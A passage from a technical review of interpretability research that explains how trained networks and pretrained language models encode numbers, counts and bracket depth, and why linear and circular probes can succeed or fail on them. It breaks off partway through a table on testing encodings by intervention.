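cos of the sum = (−0.71)(0.71) − (0.71)(−0.71)  = 0
sin of the sum = (0.71)(0.71)  + (−0.71)(−0.71) = 1
```

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. The answer 2 has a score of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each have a score of 0.71.

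With a modulus of 113 and a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 99.8% as much as the right one. The five circles give different scores to the same wrong answer. If their scores were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The output layer reads ten directions from the MLP layer, and a single sine or cosine of *a* + *b* explains 93% to 98% of the variance along each. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

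A standard linear probe would have missed nearly all of this. By the formula for circular encodings derived earlier, a linear regression for the number *a* from the five circles has an R² of about 0.006. A circular probe with a period of 113 would do even worse, because a wave that completes one cycle over the 113 values is uncorrelated with waves that complete 14 or 35. A 113-way linear classifier, however, would be exact. The circular probe fails because its period is wrong, so a researcher who suspects a circle should compute the whole spectrum, as Nanda and colleagues did, before choosing a period. Pretrained language models also have periodic features for numbers, even though their training doesn't specify a modulus.

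### The same circles, a different computation

Two networks can store their inputs the same way and still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which can't multiply the two inputs together. Both learned circular embeddings. The network with ordinary attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

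The other network used a method that they call the Pizza. It averages the two points, which puts the result inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. With a modulus of 8, four of the pairs that add up to 2 are:

| Pair | Angles | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 45° and 45° | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0 + 2 | 0° and 90° | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 + 6 | 180° and 270° | (−0.5, −0.5) |
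| 3 + 7 | 135° and 315° | (0, 0) |

The MLP layer has to treat opposite ends of the line alike, which takes an absolute value instead of a product. It turns the midpoint into

```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b))
```

The direction of this vector gives the sum, and its length depends on the difference between the inputs. For 3 + 7 the length is zero, so the method can't distinguish it from 0 + 4 or 1 + 5, whose midpoints are also at the centre. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4% and the Clock network's was 100%.

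Probing the embeddings can't distinguish these networks, because both have circles there. A linear probe for cos *w*(*a* + *b*) after the MLP layer gives some evidence, because the varying length limits its R² to about 8/π², or 0.81, even though the angle is exact for almost every pair. The outputs gave clearer evidence. After isolating a circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

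Small changes to the architecture can change which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Some of their networks stored the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while one-layer MLPs used every frequency available. An encoding that used every frequency at equal strength would be one-hot, as with the ten digits.

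In modular multiplication, as with the Othello labels, how simple an encoding looks depends on how the analyst labels the values. Earlier analyses of networks trained on this task found all frequencies in the embeddings, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of a fixed base that equals it, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. The logarithms add up to 6, which wraps round to 0, and 3⁰ is 1, the correct value of 2 × 4. When the numbers are arranged by their logarithms, the embeddings need only a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clear groups. A circular probe therefore suits these networks, but it needs to be trained on the logarithms instead of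 the ordinary values.

### Turning a trained network back into a program

In all this work, researchers had to guess the encoding. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work back from the weights to a program in a dialect of RASP. They applied the method to small GPT-2-style transformers they had trained in the ordinary way.

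The first step rewrites the residual stream without changing what the network computes. At the input, the stream is

```
E · token + P · pos
```

where `token` and `pos` are one-hot vectors for the token and its position, and *E* and *P* are the embedding matrices. An attention head averages the stream over earlier positions and multiplies the result by a matrix *V*. Both operations are linear, so the part of the output that comes from tokens is *VE* times the average of `token`. The program keeps that average as a variable, with one dimension per token in the vocabulary, and moves *VE* into whichever later operation reads it. Attention scores become tables that compare tokens or positions, much like Tracr's. MLP layers become elementwise operations.

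Layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme, because it divides each vector by a quantity that depends on all of the vector's entries. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed linear map and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

The exact program needs a separate variable for every path through the layers, so it is far too long to read. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines. The second step prunes it with causal tests. Each connection gets a gate that, when closed, replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's, which reduces the most-frequent-letter program to three lines. The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and MLP layers with simple operations from a library, such as "select the previous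 position".

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must agree with the network at every position scored during training. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table covers the network that generalised best to longer inputs.

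| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of those, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of those, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs when they implement a short program, but generalisation and successful decompilation don't always occur together. Huang and colleagues retrained the eight algorithmic networks with ten random seeds each. On one task, two networks were successfully decompiled even though none of the ten generalised, while on another, all ten generalised but only seven were decompiled.

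### One-hot variables in copying and sorting

One of the networks copies a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, after a separator. In the extracted program, the first attention layer stores the previous token at each position as a one-hot vector, so the position of 23 also holds 14. After the network outputs 14, the second layer attends to the position whose stored previous token is 14 and outputs the token there, which is 23.

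The variable is one-hot because the method starts from one-hot tokens, but the matrix that maps it into the residual stream can arrange its values in any way. A decompiled modular addition network would also have one-hot tokens as inputs, and the circles would appear only in its matrices. The copying network's stream has 64 dimensions and its vocabulary has 150 numbers, so the numbers' directions can't all be linearly independent. A linear probe could therefore fail on some properties of the previous token, such as whether it is prime, even though attention can still match the token itself. Huang and colleagues prove that the stream is a linear function of the program's variables, but a linear probe needs the variables to be a linear function of the stream, and they may not be.

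In a network trained to copy lists with repeated numbers, the encoding changes during training. These lists never repeat a pair of neighbouring numbers, so the network can find its place by matching pairs. At step 3,300, it stores the last two tokens as separate variables and adds two attention scores, one for each token in the pair. In the final version, an MLP layer combines the current token and the two before it into one variable with a slot for every possible triple. Both versions copy almost perfectly at all lengths, so the change can't be detected from accuracy.

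The sorting network has one layer and one attention head. At each number the network has output, the head attends to slightly larger numbers in the list, with most of the weight on the smallest of them. For example, when the network is sorting 10, 15, 4 and 9 and has just output 9, the head's weighted average of the one-hot tokens is a histogram with a tall bar at 10 and a shorter one at 15. The MLP layer sharpens this histogram into a nearly one-hot vector at 10, and the network outputs 10. If no larger number exists, the histogram is spread out and the MLP layer promotes the end-of-sequence token.

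The trained network relies on this average, which Tracr would forbid. The extracted program also has no counterpart to `target_pos`, the one-hot rank in Tracr's sorting program. A probe for that rank could fail on this network because the variable isn't there, even if the researcher had chosen the encoding well.

### Derivation: bracket depth as a ratio

Huang and colleagues also trained networks on strings of brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each token, the network outputs every token that could come next. For strings nested at most four deep, the extracted program has one attention step, which averages all tokens so far with equal weight. The stored variable is therefore the relative frequency of each token, including the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS).

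After "BOS a a b", the frequencies of BOS, "a" and "b" are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The depth, which is the number of brackets still open, is a ratio of these:

```
depth = (f_a − f_b) / f_BOS = (2/4 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1
```

The BOS frequency is needed because it is always 1/*n* after *n* tokens, so dividing by it turns frequencies back into counts.

A linear probe can't divide, so it can't correct for prefix length. A linear regression fitted on 20-token prefixes can recover the depth exactly by multiplying *f_a* − *f_b* by 20, but on a 100-token prefix with a depth of 3, it returns 0.6. Training on all lengths together helps only partly. If depth had the same mean and variance at every position from 11 to 150, the best linear regression would have an R² of about 0.57. Adding a one-hot position to the stream wouldn't help, just as it doesn't help a linear probe count the x's in the compiled `frac_prevs`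 network.

The sign of the depth is much easier, because *f_a* − *f_b* is positive exactly when a bracket is open, whatever the length. More generally, the depth is at least *k* when

```
f_a − f_b − k · f_BOS ≥ 0
```

which is a linear test with the same weights at every length. These tests are all the network needs. It may output "a" if the depth is below 4, "b" if the depth is above 0, and the end-of-sequence token if the depth is 0.

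A linear classifier for the depth can also work at every length. Giving depth *k* the score *k*(*f_a* − *f_b*) − (*k*²/2)*f_BOS* always gives the correct depth the highest score. For "BOS a a b", depths 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1/8 and 0. But for a string of *n* tokens, the gap between the two highest scores is 1/(2*n*), which falls from 1/8 at 4 tokens to 1/300 at 150. With noisy activations, the classifier would confuse neighbouring depths on long strings.

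A regression probe for `depth = opens - closes` could score poorly on a network that handles brackets almost perfectly, because the network stores `depth` divided by the length.

In the networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12, attention gives "a" and "b" unequal weights, so *f_a* − *f_b* can be nonzero even when every bracket is closed. For example, if a head weighted each "b" twice as much as each "a", the stored values for BOS, "a" and "b" after "BOS a a b b" would be 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and *f_a* − *f_b* would be −2/7. Halving *f_b* before subtracting corrects this. A linear probe can learn that correction, but a direction copied from the network for depth 4 would give wrong answers.

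### Limits of decompilation

These networks have one to four layers and at most 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think whole language models are unlikely to reduce to simple RASP programs, though parts of them might. Even in these small networks, the library of simple operations replaced only about a third of the attention and output tables and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

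Replacing layer normalisation with a linear map also limits the method. Five of the 14 formal-language networks that generalised failed to decompile, and all five needed the original normalisation. One of them handles brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. In principle, a network could use normalisation to cancel a factor such as the 1/*n* in the bracket frequencies. If so, the method would fail mostly on networks with a different encoding, and its successes would overstate how common equal-weight frequencies and one-hot tokens are.

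Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them on the short inputs alone. Three of the six still couldn't be decompiled. A network can evidently solve a task well within its training range without reducing to a short program of this type.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes an encoding in recurrent networks, rather than transformers, that separate linear directions don't capture. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector. The researchers trained gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, the only solution the researchers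 found was to store tokens from different positions along shared directions but at different magnitudes, which they compare to the layers of an onion.

An invented example with one dimension shows the difficulty. Let three items each be +1 or −1, and store them as

```
h = x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.01·x₃
```

The sequence +1, −1, +1 is encoded as *h* = 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. The sign of *h* gives the first item. Subtracting that item leaves −0.09, whose sign gives the second, and adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, whose sign gives the third. A linear regression from *h* to the second item has an R² of only 0.01, because the first item accounts for almost all the variance in *h*. The best threshold on *h* gets the second item right for six of the eight possible sequences. If the probe also receives the first item, it can subtract it and read the second item perfectly. An eight-way linear classifier could identify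 the whole sequence exactly from *h* alone.

Networks with 128 or more hidden units stored the token at each position in a separate linear subspace, although the researchers found these representations compatible with the onion mechanism too. The difference between sizes suggests that networks are more likely to store tokens by magnitude when they are short of dimensions. A transformer has less need to do so in a task like this, because it keeps a separate vector for every token and can read each one through attention.

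## Numbers and counts in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models are trained to predict ordinary text, not specifically to do modular addition or match brackets. But text is full of prices, dates and lines of limited length, so predicting it well requires keeping track of numbers and counts. A researcher who proposes a program for a task that involves numbers or counts can still compute the true value of every variable. But there is less reason than with Othello-GPT to expect the model to store those variables, because the task is only a small part of what the model learned.

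### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' arithmetic mistakes. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When they gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If a network stored each number as a magnitude, small errors should be more common than errors of exactly 200.

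They then trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the numbers up to 2,000 and holding out 200 of them. Each probe predicted a single digit as a point on a circle. For the tens digit of 375, the target is the point at 7 × 36°, or 252°. From the third layer on, these probes decoded every digit correctly for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but Llama's has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the digits of those numbers aren't explicit in Llama's input.

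A probe that read the whole value from a single circle of 2,000 positions gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. This is weaker evidence against such a circle than it seems, because reading the exact number takes 200 times the precision of reading a digit. Neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart on this circle, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart on a digit's circle. A probe whose answers were spread evenly within 50 of the right number would score only about 1%, despite locating the number fairly well.

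To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva flipped one of them in the middle of a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". Flipping the circle for the tens digit adds 5 to that digit, modulo 10, so the output should change to 325. The output was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close in about half. An edit based on a linear probe was exactly right less than 1% of the time. The digit circles evidently affect the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also hold redundant representations of the same number.

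### A line and several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a different shape to the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the residual stream for a number *a* as

```
helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]
```

The matrix *C* gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the residual stream. With only one period, the curve would be an ordinary helix, a circle stretched along a line. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's Fourier spectrum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The fit predicts activations from the number, so it is an encoding probe in the sense of *Beyond Decodability*.

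Here are the entries for two neighbouring numbers:

| Component | 37 | 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 38 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) |

The line and the slowest circle barely change between 37 and 38, while the faster circles change a lot. A linear regression for the number relies mainly on the line, so its predictions from noisy activations will be roughly right but rarely exact. Levy and Geva describe earlier work in which linear probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true numbers but were seldom exact.

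Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by activation patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the stream at the first number with a vector for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The vector was either the real activation for the different number or one of four approximations of it. For each approximation, the table gives the rise at its best layer as a percentage of the best rise with the real activation.

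| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| *a* mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. For addition, the helix does better than the same number of principal components, which suggests that it captures what the model needs. For division, multiplication and solving the equation, the principal components do better, and on division a polynomial does as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses. Which encoding GPT-J uses for *a* may therefore depend on the task.

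They also found that a helix for *a* + *b* fits the residual stream at the last token of a sum. They argue that the models add by rotating one number's helix by the other's, much as small transformers do for modular addition.

The digit circles and the helix are harder to tell apart than their descriptions suggest. For the units digit they agree, since both have a circle of period 10. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's targets stay at one angle for ten numbers and then jump by 36°, while the helix's slow circle turns by 3.6° with every number. Suppose the network has only the smooth circle, and write the number as 10*t* + *u*. A least-squares probe for the tens digit *t* turns the circle back by 16.2° and so decodes

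```
(3.6 · (10t + u) − 16.2) / 36  =  t + (u − 4.5)/10
```

This rounds to *t* for every *u* from 0 to 9. Without noise, the probe would therefore read the tens digit perfectly even if the network never separated it from the units. With noise, the probe's errors would fall mostly on numbers ending in 0 or 9, which decode to within 0.05 of a rounding boundary. If the network stored the tens digit by itself, the errors should depend little on the last digit. Sorting the errors by last digit would therefore distinguish the two encodings, while overall accuracy would not.

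### Probes built from waves

Given this structure, a probe with waves built into it should decode numbers better than a general one. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy for such a probe on the input embeddings of several models, and concludes that earlier work strongly underestimated how precise those embeddings are. OLMo 2 32B deviated from the pattern.

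Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the comparison to every layer of six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Their probe gives each value *v* from 0 to 999 a score:

```
score(v) = Σⱼ aⱼ · sin(fⱼ·v + φⱼ) · (wⱼ · h)
```

Training sets the size *a*, frequency *f* and phase *φ* of each wave, and the directions *w* used to read the residual stream *h*. The score is linear in *h*, so the probe is a 1,000-way linear classifier whose weights are restricted in how they vary from one value to the next.

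The restriction is useful because Štefánik and colleagues tested the probe on numbers that were missing from its training data. An ordinary linear classifier has separate weights for each number, so it couldn't learn the weights for a missing one. The sinusoidal probe computes them from the waves instead. The sinusoidal probes were more accurate than the others, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers.

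As with the held-out 7 earlier, success on unseen numbers is good evidence against a purely categorical encoding. It's weaker evidence for periods of 2, 5 and 10, because a probe that fits the frequencies of 100 waves can also match many smooth curves that never repeat. Štefánik and colleagues support the periodic interpretation by comparing Fourier spectra, and report that their models agree perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies for numbers. But they chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement. They also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excludes the OLMo model that had deviated.

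Choosing the wrong tool can change the conclusion considerably. Llama splits a number such as 123,456,789 into three tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier tokens from the last one. With the sinusoidal probe, they recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy. With TunedLens, a general method that translates activations into predicted tokens, number tokens appeared to be lost after two steps, and accuracy reached only about 50% before that. The probe's training data also mattered. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on bare arithmetic, but probes trained on arithmetic did poorly on sentences.

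Štefánik and colleagues also tried the probe on weekdays and months, training it on all but one and testing it on the one left out. It identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months in each model. It always missed the first item in the list, even when they reversed the list, which suggests that the error depends on position rather than on the particular day or month. They attribute it to the probe's handling of zero.

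### A Fourier spike doesn't guarantee a readable remainder

Many of these studies begin with a Fourier transform of a model's vectors for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Spikes in the resulting spectrum at periods 2, 5 and 10 suggest that the model stores remainders such as *n* mod 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask whether a linear probe can read *n* mod *T* when the spectrum has a spike at period *T*.

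Put all numbers with the same remainder in one class. The vectors vary in two ways: the class means differ from one another (between-class scatter), and the vectors in each class differ from their own mean (within-class scatter). If *T* divides the number of vectors *N*, then summed over all dimensions,

```
between-class scatter = (power at T and its harmonics T/2, T/3, …) / N
within-class scatter  = (power at all other nonzero frequencies) / N
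```

A wave of period *T* has the same value on every member of a class, so averaging over the class leaves it unchanged. Waves that vary within a class average to zero.

Fu and colleagues prove that if the power at *T* and its harmonics is zero, all the class means coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. They also prove that high power doesn't guarantee an accurate probe, because for any amount of power, there is a set of vectors with that much power on which every linear classifier stays within a tiny margin of chance.

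The necessary condition holds for the probes that researchers normally train, but not for every linear threshold. For example, suppose the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 lie at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 lie at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups have a mean of zero, so there is no power at period 2, yet a threshold at zero classifies six of the eight numbers correctly. Least squares and logistic regression would not find this threshold, just as they did not find disc colour in the balanced board example.

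For the warning, Fu and colleagues construct a one-dimensional encoding:

```
e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋
```

Here ⌊*n*/10⌋ is *n* divided by 10 and rounded down. Suppose *A* = 5 and *n* runs from 0 to 999. If *B* is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, those ending in 8 have values between 40 and 43, and a linear classifier gets every remainder right. If *B* is 31, the classes interleave. For example, 36, 40, 37, 41, 38 and 42 have the values 123, 124, 128, 129, 133 and 134. A ten-way linear classifier can only divide the line into ten intervals with one label each, and a long interval contains every remainder about equally often, so the classifier's accuracy can't get much above 10%. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases because it depends only on *A*.

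A power spectrum adds up all the dimensions, so it doesn't show which directions hold the signal and which hold the within-class scatter. For example, suppose the bad case still has *B* = 31, but its two terms are in separate coordinates, (5·(*n* mod 10), 31·⌊*n*/10⌋). The total power at every nonzero frequency stays the same, because the remainder term has power only at period 10 and its harmonics, where the other term has none. But a linear probe can now ignore the second coordinate and read the remainder perfectly.

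How well a linear probe can work depends on the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along the best direction. Fu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this ratio, which are far apart when within-class scatter is much larger in some directions than in others. A strong periodic signal can then be easy or nearly impossible for a linear probe to read, depending on the signal's direction.

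### The same spikes in a Transformer and an LSTM

Fu and colleagues looked for this difference in networks they trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They compared a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network with linear updates) and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network). All three had a separate token for each number from 0 to 999.

Linear probes were scored with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification. At *T* = 10, the transformer reached 85 and the Gated DeltaNet 78, equivalent to accuracies of about 87% and 80%. The LSTM stayed at chance. It had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller.

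The LSTM used a different optimiser, AdamW, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72 and the Gated DeltaNet 70, so the gap remains large. Adding residual connections, as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39 at *T* = 10 and 85 at *T* = 2. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

Changing the text gave a similar result. Every row below has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

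| Source of the number vectors | Kappa at *T* = 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | 85 |
| Transformer, at most eight numbers per context | 77 |
| Transformer, at most one number per context | 45 |
| word2vec, an older method for word embeddings | 29 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped in from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer, every number redrawn at random | Chance |
| LSTM, original text | Chance |

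The spikes still appear when every number is redrawn at random, which preserves only how often each number occurs. They also appear in a list of those frequencies, without any model, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A spike may therefore reflect how common 10, 20 and 50 are rather than arithmetic. For remainders to be readable, the transformer had to be trained on text where numbers appeared with the right words and with each other.

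These scores are meaningful only because Fu and colleagues tested the probes on held-out numbers. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labels it saw in training. A chance-level score for the LSTM therefore means that the probe didn't generalize to new numbers.

A nonlinear probe might still find the remainder in the LSTM's embeddings. Fu and colleagues repeated their comparisons with two types of nonlinear probes, small MLPs and kernel probes, but they present the results only as plots and draw no conclusion from them about the LSTM. Their stated finding is about linear readability, so it doesn't show that the embeddings contain no information about remainders.

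In eight publicly released pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, linear probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. Probes for remainders modulo 7 scored 84 on DeepSeek-V3 and near chance on the other models. These failures support the method because they show that the probe doesn't succeed on every function of the number.

Fu and colleagues criticise several earlier papers, including the study of addition modulo 113, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism seems unfair to that study, because its researchers also removed the key frequencies and saw performance fall to chance. It does apply when the spectrum is the only evidence.

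### Months and hours added in base 10

A question about months seems to call for a circle of period 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, confirm that Llama 3.1 8B has such a circle at the token that names the month. But it doesn't add on that circle. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. As a program, with January as 1, this is

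```
total  = month + offset
answer = (total − 1) mod 12 + 1
```

Someone who expected the model to go round a clock with 12 positions would write a program without `total`.

Feucht and colleagues located the relevant part of the residual stream by training a small subspace so that copying its contents from one prompt to another changed the answer as intended. At the last token, they could edit the month and the offset each almost perfectly just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

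The subspace after layer 18 was labeled "output month", and copying it from one month question to another gave the right month almost every time. That would happen whether the subspace held the sum, 14, or the month, February, so these edits alone wouldn't have revealed `total`. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two by copying between tasks. When they copied the contents from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, yet they produced different numbers. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. In the other direction, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February.

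When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, copying its activations into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary sums, with *a* + *b* as the label, and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes worked on months, weekdays and hours. The researchers could also steer the answers along those circles, though they had to scale the edit up tenfold. Circular probes for the answer itself, such as the month on a circle of 12, didn't work reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The researchers searched only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle. The copying experiments don't depend on that search.

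As with black and white in Othello, the human label works in some places. A probe with period 12 suits the month at its own token and the answer in late layers. The sum in between needs a probe with a different period and a different target. How widely this holds is unclear, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that add forwards in time.

### Counting characters in a line

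Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters since the last one, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It also has to learn how long each token is, because its input doesn't include token lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

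A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. The researchers say this high R² doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single line. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among the 150 averages.

The probes' accuracy would not have shown that the counts lie on a curve. An R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. The study's 150-way linear classifier, which does not require the values to lie on a line, also has a typical error of five.

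The researchers found the same structure without using labels, by breaking activations into features that are each active only occasionally. Ten of these features respond to overlapping ranges of the count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges are wider for larger counts. Usually two or three features are active at a time, and their strengths show where the count falls between them. A researcher who looked at one feature at a time might call this a categorical encoding with blurry categories, but the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same vectors.

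#### Why neither 1 dimension nor 150

Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, which the researchers call inefficient and sensitive to errors in the estimated count. If all the counts shared a single dimension, neighbouring counts would have to be some minimum distance apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Normalisation makes this worse by rescaling long vectors. A curve through several dimensions can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length.

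One dimension also makes comparison difficult. As with scalar keys in Tracr, the attention score for two scalar counts has no peak where they are nearly equal. A curve allows the head to rotate one count before comparing it with the other. In a simplified version with one circle, put the current count *i* at an angle of 2*i* degrees and the line width *k* at 2*k* degrees. If the head turns the current count by another 10°, the score is

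```
cos(2(k − i − 5)°)
```

It peaks when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. For a 50-character line, it peaks at a count of 45, and for an 80-character line, it peaks at 75.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does something very similar with more complicated curves. Newline tokens carry the line width, and certain heads attend to them as the current character count approaches that width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its weights, the direction for each count aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

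Later, the model compares the number of remaining characters with the length of the next word. It stores these two variables in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so it can use a single linear threshold to decide whether the word fits. The encoding again suits the next operation, with a curve for finding near-matches and a flatter encoding for a simple comparison.

#### From a curve to a variable in use

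A curve through 150 averages doesn't show whether the model uses the curve or which variable produced it. The number of tokens in the line rises with the number of characters, so token count would produce a blurred version of the same curve. The digit circles and the helix have the same limitations until someone tests them by editing them.

In this study, removing the count subspace in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers also substituted the average vectors for other counts in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. These results are decent evidence that the model uses the curve as a count, though substituting whole averages doesn't test whether each bend in the curve matters.

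The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They now think they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also started with one-dimensional regressions and hadn't expected the line width to appear only at line breaks. The features later showed them which variables to look for and where. The regression was probably the least harmful of those early choices, because it reached 0.985 with the right label despite the curve.

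## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the encoding

An intervention can show that a network uses a variable, and it can also test how the network encodes that variable, as long as the same edit would have different outcomes under the rival encodings.

### Changing a 3 to a 7

Suppose a network must repeat a digit, and we want to change the stored digit from 3 to 7. If the encoding is categorical, the edit empties slot 3 and fills slot 7. If it is scalar, the edit adds 4 along one direction. If it is circular with period 10, the edit rotates the point by 4 × 36°, or 144°.

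A common shortcut is to average the activations for each digit and add the difference, *e*(7) − *e*(3). Adding this to a 3 produces *e*(7) under any encoding, so success doesn't distinguish between encodings. To distinguish between them, we have to add only part of the vector or add it to a different digit.

| Edit | Categorical | Scalar | Circular, period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, starting from 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
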